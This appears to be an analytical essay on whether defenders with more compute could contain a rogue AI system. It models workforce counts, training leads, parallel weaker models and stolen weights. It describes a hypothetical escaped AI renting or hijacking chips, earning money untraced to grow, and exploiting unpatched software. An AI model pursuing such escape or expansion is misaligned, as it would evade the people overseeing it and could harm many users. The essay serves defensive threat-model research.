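The amount of compute needed to train a frontier model affects what defenders can safely share. A post by backslashN describes a proposal to make algorithmic progress public, on the grounds that governments would monitor every cluster big enough to use it. If a frontier model can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters may already be big enough. Publishing would help legitimate developers check each other's work, but it would also let the rogue AI train a better model on the same chips.

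### What a training lead does to g

For some capabilities, all that matters is whether a model has crossed a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues mention helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a weapon. For that kind of attack, g is close to 0 until the rogue system's model can do the task reliably. After that g is close to 1, however much better the defenders' models are, because a better model doesn't make the weaker one less able to do the task. A training lead therefore gives defenders time, between one and three and a half years for a hundredfold lead by the estimates above. That time helps only if defenders use it, for example to repair old software or to require companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so a rogue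 system may not have to wait until it can train its own.

In other kinds of work, such as finding flaws before an attacker does or following an intruder through a large network for weeks, being ahead helps at every level. Here g stays below 1 for as long as the lead lasts. Its value depends on how one converts training compute into quality, and the table uses two conversions. In the first, quality is inversely proportional to the error rate, as in the scaling law. In the second, quality follows METR's trend in task length. The handicaps are for the case where defenders redirect 1% of the fleet, all their systems are trustworthy, and β = 0.5.

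| Lead in effective training compute | g, by error rate | g, by task length | Largest handicap offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2-fold (10^26 operations against 5 × 10^25) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 4.5–5.6 |
| 12-fold (the same, with algorithms a year ahead) | 0.68 | 0.30 | 5.9–13 |
| 100-fold | 0.49 | 0.11 | 8.2–38 |

With the steeper conversion, a hundredfold lead in training compute helps defenders nearly as much as redirecting the entire fleet with equal models, and that redirection offset a fortyfold handicap. With the flatter conversion, the same lead helps about as much as redirecting 4% of the fleet instead of 1%. No experiment has established which conversion is closer to the truth for defensive work.

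The defenders' own rules may determine how much they gain from a better model. If a person has to approve an AI's work every hour, the AI never does tasks longer than an hour, and on those the better model succeeds only slightly more often. The rogue system has no such rule and can use its model for tasks as long as the model can manage. A defender who keeps hourly approvals would therefore be using a lead in task length, which has no upper limit, only to raise a success rate that can't exceed 100%.

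## Inference compute counted as AI workers

Legitimate actors don't have to spend their lead in chips on training better models. They can also run more copies of a model they already have, in which case extra chips work much like extra staff. A simple division gives the size of that staff:

**workers = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker**

A "worker" is enough output to replace one person's eight-hour day, on tasks the model can do at all. Since chips run around the clock, the number of workers is the number of tokens they generate in 24 hours divided by the number of tokens a day's work takes. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word.

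Analysts know the number of chips to within a factor of about two, but the other terms are much less certain. Output per chip varies 40-fold with the amount of text in the model's context, and estimates of the number of tokens in a day's work differ by a factor of 33.

### How many tokens make a day's work

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates in two ways how many tokens equal a person's day of work. The first uses a human thinking speed of about 380 words per minute, which gives about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second uses OpenAI's GPT-5's performance on METR's software tasks, because an AI token may be worth less than a token of human thought. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

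OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference at the time, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. That output equals the work of 80 million people when compared with the speed of human thought, or of 2.4 to 24 million when compared using METR's tasks. Combining the methods gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method divides the chips' operations per second by those of a human brain, perhaps 10^15, and gives only about 100,000 workers.

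Better data on chips wouldn't narrow this range much. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* identifies the number of tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured. Total token counts don't help either, because they include text that models read. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on the AI service OpenRouter, against 1.4 trillion for humans, but that the agents were mostly rereading text they had already seen.

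### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky made an influential estimate of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

Karnofsky supposes that a model trained around 2036 can do anything a person working remotely could do. Based on a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips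 and find ways to run more copies on each chip, which might bring their number into the billions.

The result depends heavily on how much compute is assumed for training the AI and for running each copy. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Using her central estimate would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million. His training run is 10,000 times larger than 10^26 operations, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Dividing a training run of 10^26 operations by the compute needed to run GPT-5, based on Epoch AI's figures rather than the brain-based estimate, gives between about 140,000 and 5 million years of work.

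Critics doubt that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year. A manager given a million extra staff would have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy before the staff could do much. A thousand office workers are harder to direct than a thousand robots in a mine, because office workers have to do things in the right order without getting in each other's way. Research results also have to pass through manufacturing, trials and regulators before they earn much. At 2021 prices, 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Critics therefore expect governments to pay for such a project and to direct the AI towards weapons, surveillance and control of resources.

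AI systems could do some of the managing, and companies will have had years of practice with weaker models by then. Managing also gets harder as the workforce grows, so it is a bigger problem for a legitimate fleet with hundreds of millions of AI workers than for a rogue system with thousands. But the critics don't think a takeover requires such numbers, so the objection is little reason to think a small rogue system is safe.

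Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes fewer but faster workers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies running day and night at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking as 42 million people working 40 hours a week. At 100 times human speed, they would match 420 million people, which is close to Karnofsky's figure. Amodei adds that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for the copies to work at full speed.

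### How many tokens the world's chips can write

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and that every user gets at least 35 tokens per second. Epoch fitted the calculation to 111 test runs on real chips. The fit implied that the chips reach about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

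If each request contains 8,000 tokens and the model writes 1,000 in reply, the chips can generate 20 billion tokens per second. That falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, and to 500 million with 128,000.

Anyone can download Kimi K2.6, so it suits a comparison in which both sides run equally good models. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* for June 2026, open models had trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January.

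Forty percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 8 million, half of the fleet in the running example. If the rest of the fleet performs as well per H100e, the whole fleet can write 40 billion, 12 billion or 1 billion tokens per second, depending on the length of the input. Many older chips would do worse. But Epoch treats each request as a fresh start, whereas an agent can reuse stored results from earlier in the same job. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long jobs with many turns now dominate the traffic, and its benchmark for coding agents reuses more than 95% of stored text. The 25,000-token case is therefore a reasonable but rough middle estimate.

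### The two workforces

The table applies each method to both sides. The middle case uses 2.5 million tokens for a day's work, roughly the geometric mean of METR's figures of 800,000 and 8 million.

| Method | Whole fleet (16 million H100e) | 1% of fleet (160,000 H100e) | Rogue system (10,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day, 25,000-token inputs | 4.3 billion | 43 million | 2.7 million |
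| Middle case: 2.5 million tokens a day, 25,000-token inputs | 415 million | 4.1 million | 260,000 |
| Same workers per chip as OpenAI in 2025 | 233 million | 2.3 million | 146,000 |
| 8 million tokens a day, 128,000-token inputs | 11 million | 108,000 | 6,800 |
| Operations of a human brain | 3.3 million | 33,000 | 2,100 |

The estimates differ more than a thousandfold, but in all of them defenders who redirect 1% of the fleet have 16 times as many workers as the rogue system. The uncertain terms are the same for both sides, so they cancel. The advantage of 4 in the running example therefore doesn't depend on how many tokens make a day's work.

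The absolute number of workers matters for jobs that need a certain number of people, however many the other side has. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together employ about 10,000 people. A rogue system with 6,800 workers could do a good deal of hacking and fraud, and one with 2.7 million would have more workers than the world's largest employer.

Other counts vary just as widely. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide, even though it allows each one 57.6 million tokens a month, close to the middle case. One of its methods estimates how many workers the AI industry's $90 billion of annual revenue could pay for, rather than how many the chips could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, consider the chips that manufacturers can build with the memory shipped from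 2025 through 2027. Running nonstop, these chips could supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees with the best models, or 8 billion with a cheaper open model. The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to *Counting AGIs*.

Epoch AI expects token supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips. At that rate, the fleet in the middle case would reach 1.4 billion workers by the end of 2026, and a rogue system that gained no chips would be outnumbered 5,400 to 1 instead of 1,600 to 1. But better software helps both sides. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a rogue system that kept up with new models could get more work of the same quality from its old chips.

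Most of the fleet's AI workers are already in use, though that doesn't settle how many their owners could reassign in a crisis. Demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, and Epoch AI expects a compute shortage if that continues. A shortage would also raise the rent that a rogue AI pays for its chips.

### Fast copies and many copies

The count treats ten copies working for one day as equal to one copy working for ten days. That is reasonable if defenders have to check a thousand separate programs for flaws, but less so when each step depends on the last, as when they follow an intruder from one machine to the next.

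Leading models wrote about 30 to 60 tokens per second in spring 2026. At 35 tokens per second, one copy would finish a person's day of work in less than two hours if the work took 240,000 tokens, the estimate based on thinking speed. In the middle case of 2.5 million tokens, it would need about 20 hours, which makes it slower than the person it replaces. Amodei's speeds of 10 to 100 times human would require about 870 to 8,700 tokens per second in the middle case, or 83 to 830 by the thinking-speed estimate.

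Speeding up a single copy is expensive because of the way chips use memory. Before writing each token, they have to read the model's weights, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, along with a cache of stored results for each conversation. A single reading of the weights serves every conversation that the chips are handling at the time. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation for a rack of 72 GB200 chips and 8,000-token inputs, writing 1,000 tokens in each of B conversations takes

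**the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds**

The first expression is the computing time and the second is the time to move data. One conversation alone takes about 0.87 seconds, and 870 together take 1.3 seconds. Giving the whole rack to one copy therefore makes that copy only 1.5 times faster and cuts the rack's total output by more than 99%. Communication delays make real racks slower than this, but the trade-off remains.

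Defenders with plenty of chips can run a few urgent jobs this way. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, companies gain speed with much less extra compute. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast bases this estimate on memory bandwidth rather than operations per second, because memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text.

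Memory also limits what a rogue system can do with ordinary servers. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 after loading Kimi K2.6. Each conversation's cache takes about 280 megabytes per 8,000 tokens, so the remaining memory can hold caches for about 500 conversations of 8,000 tokens, or about 30 of 128,000. A rogue system could run far fewer agents at once if each had to keep track of a long, complicated operation.

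### Work that waits

Suppose closing a software flaw takes ten days, two to write the fix and eight to approve, test and install it. If AI workers wrote the fix 100 times faster, the total would fall to about eight days, making the whole job only 1.25 times faster. More workers could fix many flaws in parallel, but each fix would still take about eight days to reach users.

An attacker can exploit that wait. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser. The model studied fixes that hadn't yet reached users, worked out which flaws they closed, and built working attacks for about $1,000 each, with no human input. The rogue system in the running example uses about $600,000 worth of chips a day, enough for 600 such attacks if it could find that many targets.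 Defenders had already written the fixes, so a larger workforce wouldn't have helped the users who were still waiting for them.

Medicine has even longer delays. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that any drug approved by 2030 will already have been in development in 2025, and that physical research will advance less than digital research. A rogue system would also have to wait for materials and machines to build a weapon or a factory, so it gains most from attacks that take place entirely on computers.

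### Human review

Legitimate organisations usually want a person to check important work, and they have reason to check the work of current AI systems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, citing OpenAI's figures, writes that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. He adds that spending 40 times as much on compute bought only three times as many hours of work.

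Leading developers can run millions of AI workers by Epoch AI's count, but their own research has sped up far less than one would expect from that many workers. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster in early 2026, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

The need for human review can cancel the defenders' lead in chips. Suppose that one person can supervise 20 AI workers and that defenders have 10,000 qualified reviewers. Defenders can then use only 200,000 AI workers, whether they redirect 1% of the fleet or all of it. In the middle case, the rogue system has 260,000 workers and doesn't need anyone's approval. With β = 0.5, the defenders' advantage falls from 4 to about 0.9, so they lose even before any other handicap is counted. Supervising all 4.1 million workers that 1% of the fleet could run would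 take more than 200,000 reviewers.

Defenders can raise this limit without hiring by having software check work that has a clear test, such as whether a patch stops a known attack. They can also have AI systems review each other's work, but this requires trusting the reviewers. For work that still needs a person's judgement, the number of qualified people limits how much gets done, and adding chips only increases the amount of work waiting for them.

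### Why the argument cuts both ways

By Karnofsky's arithmetic, whoever controls more chips has the larger workforce. He assumes that AI systems everywhere, including those people rely on for help, coordinate against humanity. In that case the 415 million workers on the legitimate fleet work against humanity too, and every chip that companies add increases the danger. If nearly all of those systems instead do what their owners intend, they outnumber a rogue system's 260,000 workers by 1,600 to 1. Which case applies depends on what share of the systems can be trusted, and token counts don't measure that.

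Both sides can also use the money their AI workers earn to rent more chips. The rogue system's 260,000 workers cost $600,000 a day to run, or about $2.30 each. If each earned $5 a day, the system could pay its rent and double in size, provided that nobody traced the payments and more chips were available. But legitimate companies have many more AI workers and can sell the same labour at a similar cost. As they do, the price should fall towards the cost of running the chips, leaving the rogue system little profit to spend on growth.

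Holding back human-level AI could therefore have a drawback. Karnofsky thinks a world with few such systems might be more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped AI could copy itself with little competition for server space. It would also face fewer rivals for paid work. Companies that left chips free as a reserve for defence would have to keep an escaped system from renting or hijacking those chips first.

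## Whether many weaker AI systems can match one stronger system

If defenders have sixteen AI workers for every one the rogue system has, and all the workers are equally capable, defenders have a large advantage. But the rogue system might have the better model, for example because it escaped before its developer released it, or because defenders' rules limit them to older, tested models. Defenders would then need their greater numbers to compensate for having weaker workers.

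If the rogue system's model is g times as good per unit of compute, and rules and delays don't handicap the defenders, the break-even condition implies that the defenders need more than g^(1/β) times as much compute to win. Against a model twice as good (g = 2), this threshold is 2 times as much compute if β = 1, 4 times if β = 0.5, 16 times if β = 0.25 and about 1,000 times if β = 0.1.

### Repeated attempts

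The simplest way to use many weak systems is to give them all the same problem. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so at least one succeeds about 95% of the time.

However, a 1% success rate on a test doesn't guarantee this. The model might have a 1% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the others. In the second case, 300 attempts at each problem solve no more problems than one attempt does.

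Somebody also has to recognise the right answer. Among 300 attempts, about three will be good. If a computer can test each answer, throwing out the bad ones takes almost no effort. Otherwise, the good ones may go unrecognised.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts with and without a reliable way to check the answers. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model of the time, real software faults to repair, with tests that showed whether a repair worked. It repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, well above the 43% that the best system then available repaired in one attempt. They also gave maths problems to a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the final answer was chosen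 by a vote or by another model's scores, the share solved rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The Pythia family of models solved none of the programming-contest problems in the same study, even with 10,000 attempts at each. More recently, *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested models on 49 tasks that involve breaking cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 solved none, Sonnet 4.5 solved nine and Mythos 5 solved 42, including four that no other Claude model in the comparison could solve. A model that scores zero may still have a tiny chance of success, but defenders can't rely on that chance.

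Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if agents' errors are independent and close to 1 if they nearly always err together. When N agents each estimate a quantity and somebody averages the estimates, the result is as accurate as that of

**N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

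independent agents. With ρ = 0.1, 16 agents are worth 6.4 independent ones, and 1,600 agents are worth just under 10. Defenders could lower ρ by using models from several developers, which would help more than running further copies of the same one.

### Exchanging training for running compute

A weaker model can also compensate by spending longer on each problem. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested this in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 small models that learned by playing against themselves and looked ahead before each move, then varied how far they looked ahead. A model trained with a tenth as much compute could play equally well by using about 15 times as much compute during play. This works only up to a point, because each model's play stops improving once it looks far enough ahead.

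Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of games. A toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins, gives the same result. In that model, a player with sixteen times its opponent's compute wins 16 games out of 17. So a larger number of systems can help a great deal even if only the best plan counts, provided that both sides draw their plans from the same pool and can tell which of their own plans is best.

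Extra plans help the defenders much less if the stronger model's plans are better on average. Suppose that the quality of each side's plans follows a bell curve of the same width, but the rogue system's average is one standard deviation higher. If the rogue system draws up 100 plans and the defenders draw up 1,600, the extra plans raise the defenders' best one by only about 0.9 standard deviations, so the rogue system's best plan would still be better on average.

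Language models show a similar pattern. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five cheap models, given up to four times the budget of a single answer, with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. On maths problems, the best of the cheap models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, improved from 77% to 87%. Opus scored 95% and cost less per problem than Flash did with its larger budget. On tasks in simulated phone and web apps, Flash improved from 49% to 51%, while Opus scored 93%.

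The app tasks were harder to retry because every action changed the app's data. A model could compare several plans beforehand, but it couldn't try one, discard the result and start again. Defenders often can't retry either, for example after shutting down the wrong server or alerting an intruder too early. A cheaper model isn't weaker at everything, though. In programming, Flash solved 99% of the problems on its first attempt, and Opus solved 93%.

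A fourfold budget is small compared with the defenders' lead in the running example. But *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) tested larger budgets. At the same total compute, its best arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model was still about 13% less accurate than a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Teams of agents

Agents can share what they learn instead of working separately. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave twelve long tasks to Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. The tasks included speeding up programs for AI chips, writing computer-checked proofs and attacking a browser in a test environment. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer graded its attempts.

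Ten teams of ten agents, whose members posted notes to a shared forum, did better than 100 agents working separately on ten of twelve tasks. The difference was largest on a hard proof, where a single agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100, the best of the 100 separate agents scored 19, and the best of the ten teams scored 55. At equal cost, the teams beat the frontier model GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks.

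Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and on all four it scored lower than a team of 64 and lower than the best of ten teams of ten. Ten small teams produce ten results to choose from instead of one. Large groups also tend to settle on one approach too soon.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents using the same total compute, in 260 combinations of task, model and team structure. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to do worse if a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks.

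Kim and colleagues found that a coordinator who checked the work stopped many errors from spreading, while Wang and colleagues found that a manager who assigned the work made their teams perform worse. The automatic scorer may explain the difference, since it already did the checking a coordinator would otherwise do. The results also depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that dividing up the work of writing provably correct programs helped Gemini 3 but not GPT-5 or two Claude models.

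### Finding software flaws

The closest real test of weak models against a strong one involved Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large organisations access to this model through Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic described some of the flaws Mythos had found, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Other researchers then tried to find the same flaws with weaker models, and their success depended heavily on how much help the models got.

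Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave the models the most help. He gave eight cheap or open-weight models the single function that contained a flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, told them what the function did, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw. Only one model fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort works for AISLE, a security company whose product can run on many different models, so the company benefits if people believe that the choice of model matters little.

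*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models had been told which code to examine and given hints about the kind of flaw to look for. Fort acknowledges that his tests start only after somebody has found the right piece of code, but he argues that defenders could do without this help by running cheap models over all of the code.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave models less help. They chose six flaws linked to Mythos and gave each model the whole file containing the flaw (two files for FreeBSD), up to about 4,500 lines. Each model had three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1, and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. (The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists dates from May 2025, so it may have been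 an older model.) The models usually reported some other plausible problem in the same file.

Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD flaw every time when Fort showed it only the relevant function, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model. GPT-5.5's successes were also concentrated in two of the six flaws, one of which it found three times and the other twice. If its 28% success rate had applied equally to every flaw, three attempts at each would have found nearly four of the six on average. Each stage was limited to 15 minutes at most, so longer searches might have found more. *Code-Augur* (2026) used an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, inside a more elaborate search program, which took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a flaw first reported by Mythos.

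Cheap models that search everything also raise many false alarms. When Fort gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each, they still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Ordinary code may be easier to judge than newly repaired code. But if a program had 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model caught all ten but wrongly flagged a tenth of the rest, defenders would have to sort ten real flaws from 999 false alarms.

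Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its lead at finding them on a fixed budget is less clear. A model that can exploit a flaw can prove that the flaw is real, so people don't have to check it themselves. In curl, heavily examined software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found only one minor flaw.

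*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared firms that had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic excludes. The firms with Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and repaired them as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, though the number exploited didn't change. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free usage, so the study can't separate the effects of a better model and much more searching.

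### Longer attempts in hacking exercises

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, measures how much a single system gains from more compute. It reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

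In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. Extra tokens helped most in areas such as software, hacking and maths, where agents can check their work. On a test of health advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. A rogue system with the better model would therefore get more out of each additional chip, so g could rise as both sides spent more. The break-even condition treats g as fixed, so it may overstate how well many weaker systems can substitute for a stronger one.

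### Kasparov against the World

A 1999 chess game is a human example of one strong player against a large group. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, played over the internet against "the World", more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who voted on each move. Each side had about a day per move. Young experts recommended moves to the World, and its members analysed the position on a public forum, which Kasparov could read.

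Kasparov beat the World after 62 moves and four months, and said that he had never put so much effort into a game. Nearly all of his opponents would have lost easily on their own, so working together made them much stronger. The strongest analysts probably contributed far more than the number of voters did. The World also had trouble coordinating. Late in the game, a recommendation from Irina Krush, whose analysis it had often followed, didn't arrive in time for one vote, and the World chose a worse move.

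Outnumbering Kasparov 50,000 to one wasn't enough to beat him because his opponents had to agree on a single move each turn. If he had played them in 50,000 separate games at the same pace, he would have had less than two seconds for each move. Defenders could similarly split up the work of repairing thousands of unrelated programs, but outwitting a single intruder is more like the game Kasparov won.

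### What β might be

Dividing the logarithm of each experiment's improvement by the logarithm of its increase in compute gives a rough value of β. The last column applies each value to the running example, where defenders who redirect 1% of the fleet have 16 times the rogue system's compute.

| Task | Increase in compute | Improvement | β | Advantage from 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
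| Length of hacking exercises (AISI) | 20-fold | 2 to 14 hours | 0.65 | 6.1 |
| A hard proof, in teams of ten (Wang and colleagues) | 100-fold | 3.5 to 55 points | 0.60 | 5.2 |
| Speeding up a program for AI chips, in a team of ten (Wang and colleagues) | 10-fold | 1.8 times as fast | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| Repairing software, with tests (Brown and colleagues) | 250-fold | 15.9% to 56% | 0.23 | 1.9 |
| Maths without a way to check answers (Brown and colleagues) | 100-fold | 40.5% to 41.4% | 0.005 | 1.0 |

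These values of β depend on both the task and the measure. When the measure is a success rate, β falls towards zero as the rate nears 100%. In Hex, when the measure is the odds of winning, β for running compute is about 1.

When systems search code for flaws, β probably starts close to 1, because they can examine different parts of a program or notice different things. β falls as the easy flaws run out. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each search has a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 0.1% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. One search finds about 5 flaws, 16 searches find about 42, and 1,600 find about 90. β is about 0.76 between 1 and 16 searches, but only about 0.39 between 1 and 1,600. The ten remaining flaws are all hard ones, which a rogue system with a better model might find quickly.

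Every model AISI used to test its own systems' security found something worth fixing, and the models had different strengths. This suggests that defenders can keep β high for longer by using a variety of models.

Writing patches for separate programs should also have a β near 1 as long as tests can show whether each patch works. Monitoring logs of network activity should too, until there are enough systems to read all of them. After that, extra copies only reread the same logs and probably miss the same things. In both kinds of work, β drops if people have to review every patch or alarm.

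β is probably much lower for work that depends on one good plan, such as predicting where an intruder will go next. The chip-program result suggests about 0.25 if a computer can score the plans, and the maths result suggests close to zero if nobody can. β shouldn't fall below zero even where teams do worse than single agents, because defenders can always run one agent and leave the other chips idle.

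Nobody has published a general estimate of β for defence against a rogue AI. The value of 0.5 in the running example is within the range for tasks whose results can be reliably checked, but it is too optimistic for planning around other tasks. With β = 0.25, 16 times the compute gives defenders only a twofold advantage, so a rogue system with a model twice as good would match them even if their rules did not handicap them at all.

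## What stolen or leaked model weights give a rogue system

A rogue system that obtains the weights of a better model that a legitimate developer trained needs only enough chips to run it. Training takes far more computing power than running a single copy, so the weights can give the rogue system the benefit of most of the computing power the developer used, without any of the developer's chips.

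### Making a model and running it

A training run of 10^26 operations is about one and a half times as large as GPT-5's, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. It would occupy about 7,900 H100s for a year if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a fifth of its 8-bit peak. Renting them at $2.50 per chip per hour would cost roughly $170 million. The rogue system's 10,000 H100e would take nine and a half months and could do nothing else in that time.

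A server with eight H100s can run a model the size of Kimi K2.6. At the same price per GPU, it rents for $20 an hour, or $175,000 a year, which is about a thousandth of the rent for the training run.

Counting operations gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model that uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token. Generating a token takes about two operations for each of those parameters, so the same number of operations would be enough to generate about 110 trillion tokens. At 2.5 million tokens for a day's work, that is 44 million working days. Actual output would be lower, because chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed when they generate text than when they train a model.

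### Chips needed for one copy

A server can run a model only if its chips can hold all of the model's weights in memory. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, but anyone with the file can compress it to 8 or 4 bits per weight, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows how many H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, it takes just to hold the weights of three open models. The sizes of Inkling and Kimi K3, both from July 2026, come from Tunguz (2026).

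| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 25 | 13 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 70 | 35 | 18 |

These are minimums, since the chips also need room for the text they are working on.

Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design. Much of the model consists of sections called experts, and only a few of them run for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses about 9% of its parameters at a time, so it writes much faster than an ordinary model of its size. But the next token may need different experts, so the chips have to hold all of them in memory. The design therefore raises the number of chips needed for a first copy but reduces the computation needed for each token. This suits a rogue system with thousands of chips better than one with a single hijacked server.

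The leading closed developers don't publish the sizes of their models. If one of those models had 5 trillion parameters, it would fill four eight-chip servers even at 4 bits per weight. The rogue system in the running example could still run about 300 copies, each serving many conversations at once.

### What a thief gets and what stays behind

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes access to the weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) attributes this to the weights combining the results of a developer's compute, data and algorithms. But it cites the research organisation RAND's qualification that a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost only in some cases.

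Stolen weights are as useful to a thief as to the developer for using the model, but not for making the next one. Most developers of open-weight models don't release their training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). People who download such a model can run and adapt it, but they can't repeat the training. A rogue system that stole weights would be in the same position. It would also lack the developer's unpublished methods and the software that turns a model into a useful agent, though a model that is good at programming could help rebuild the software.

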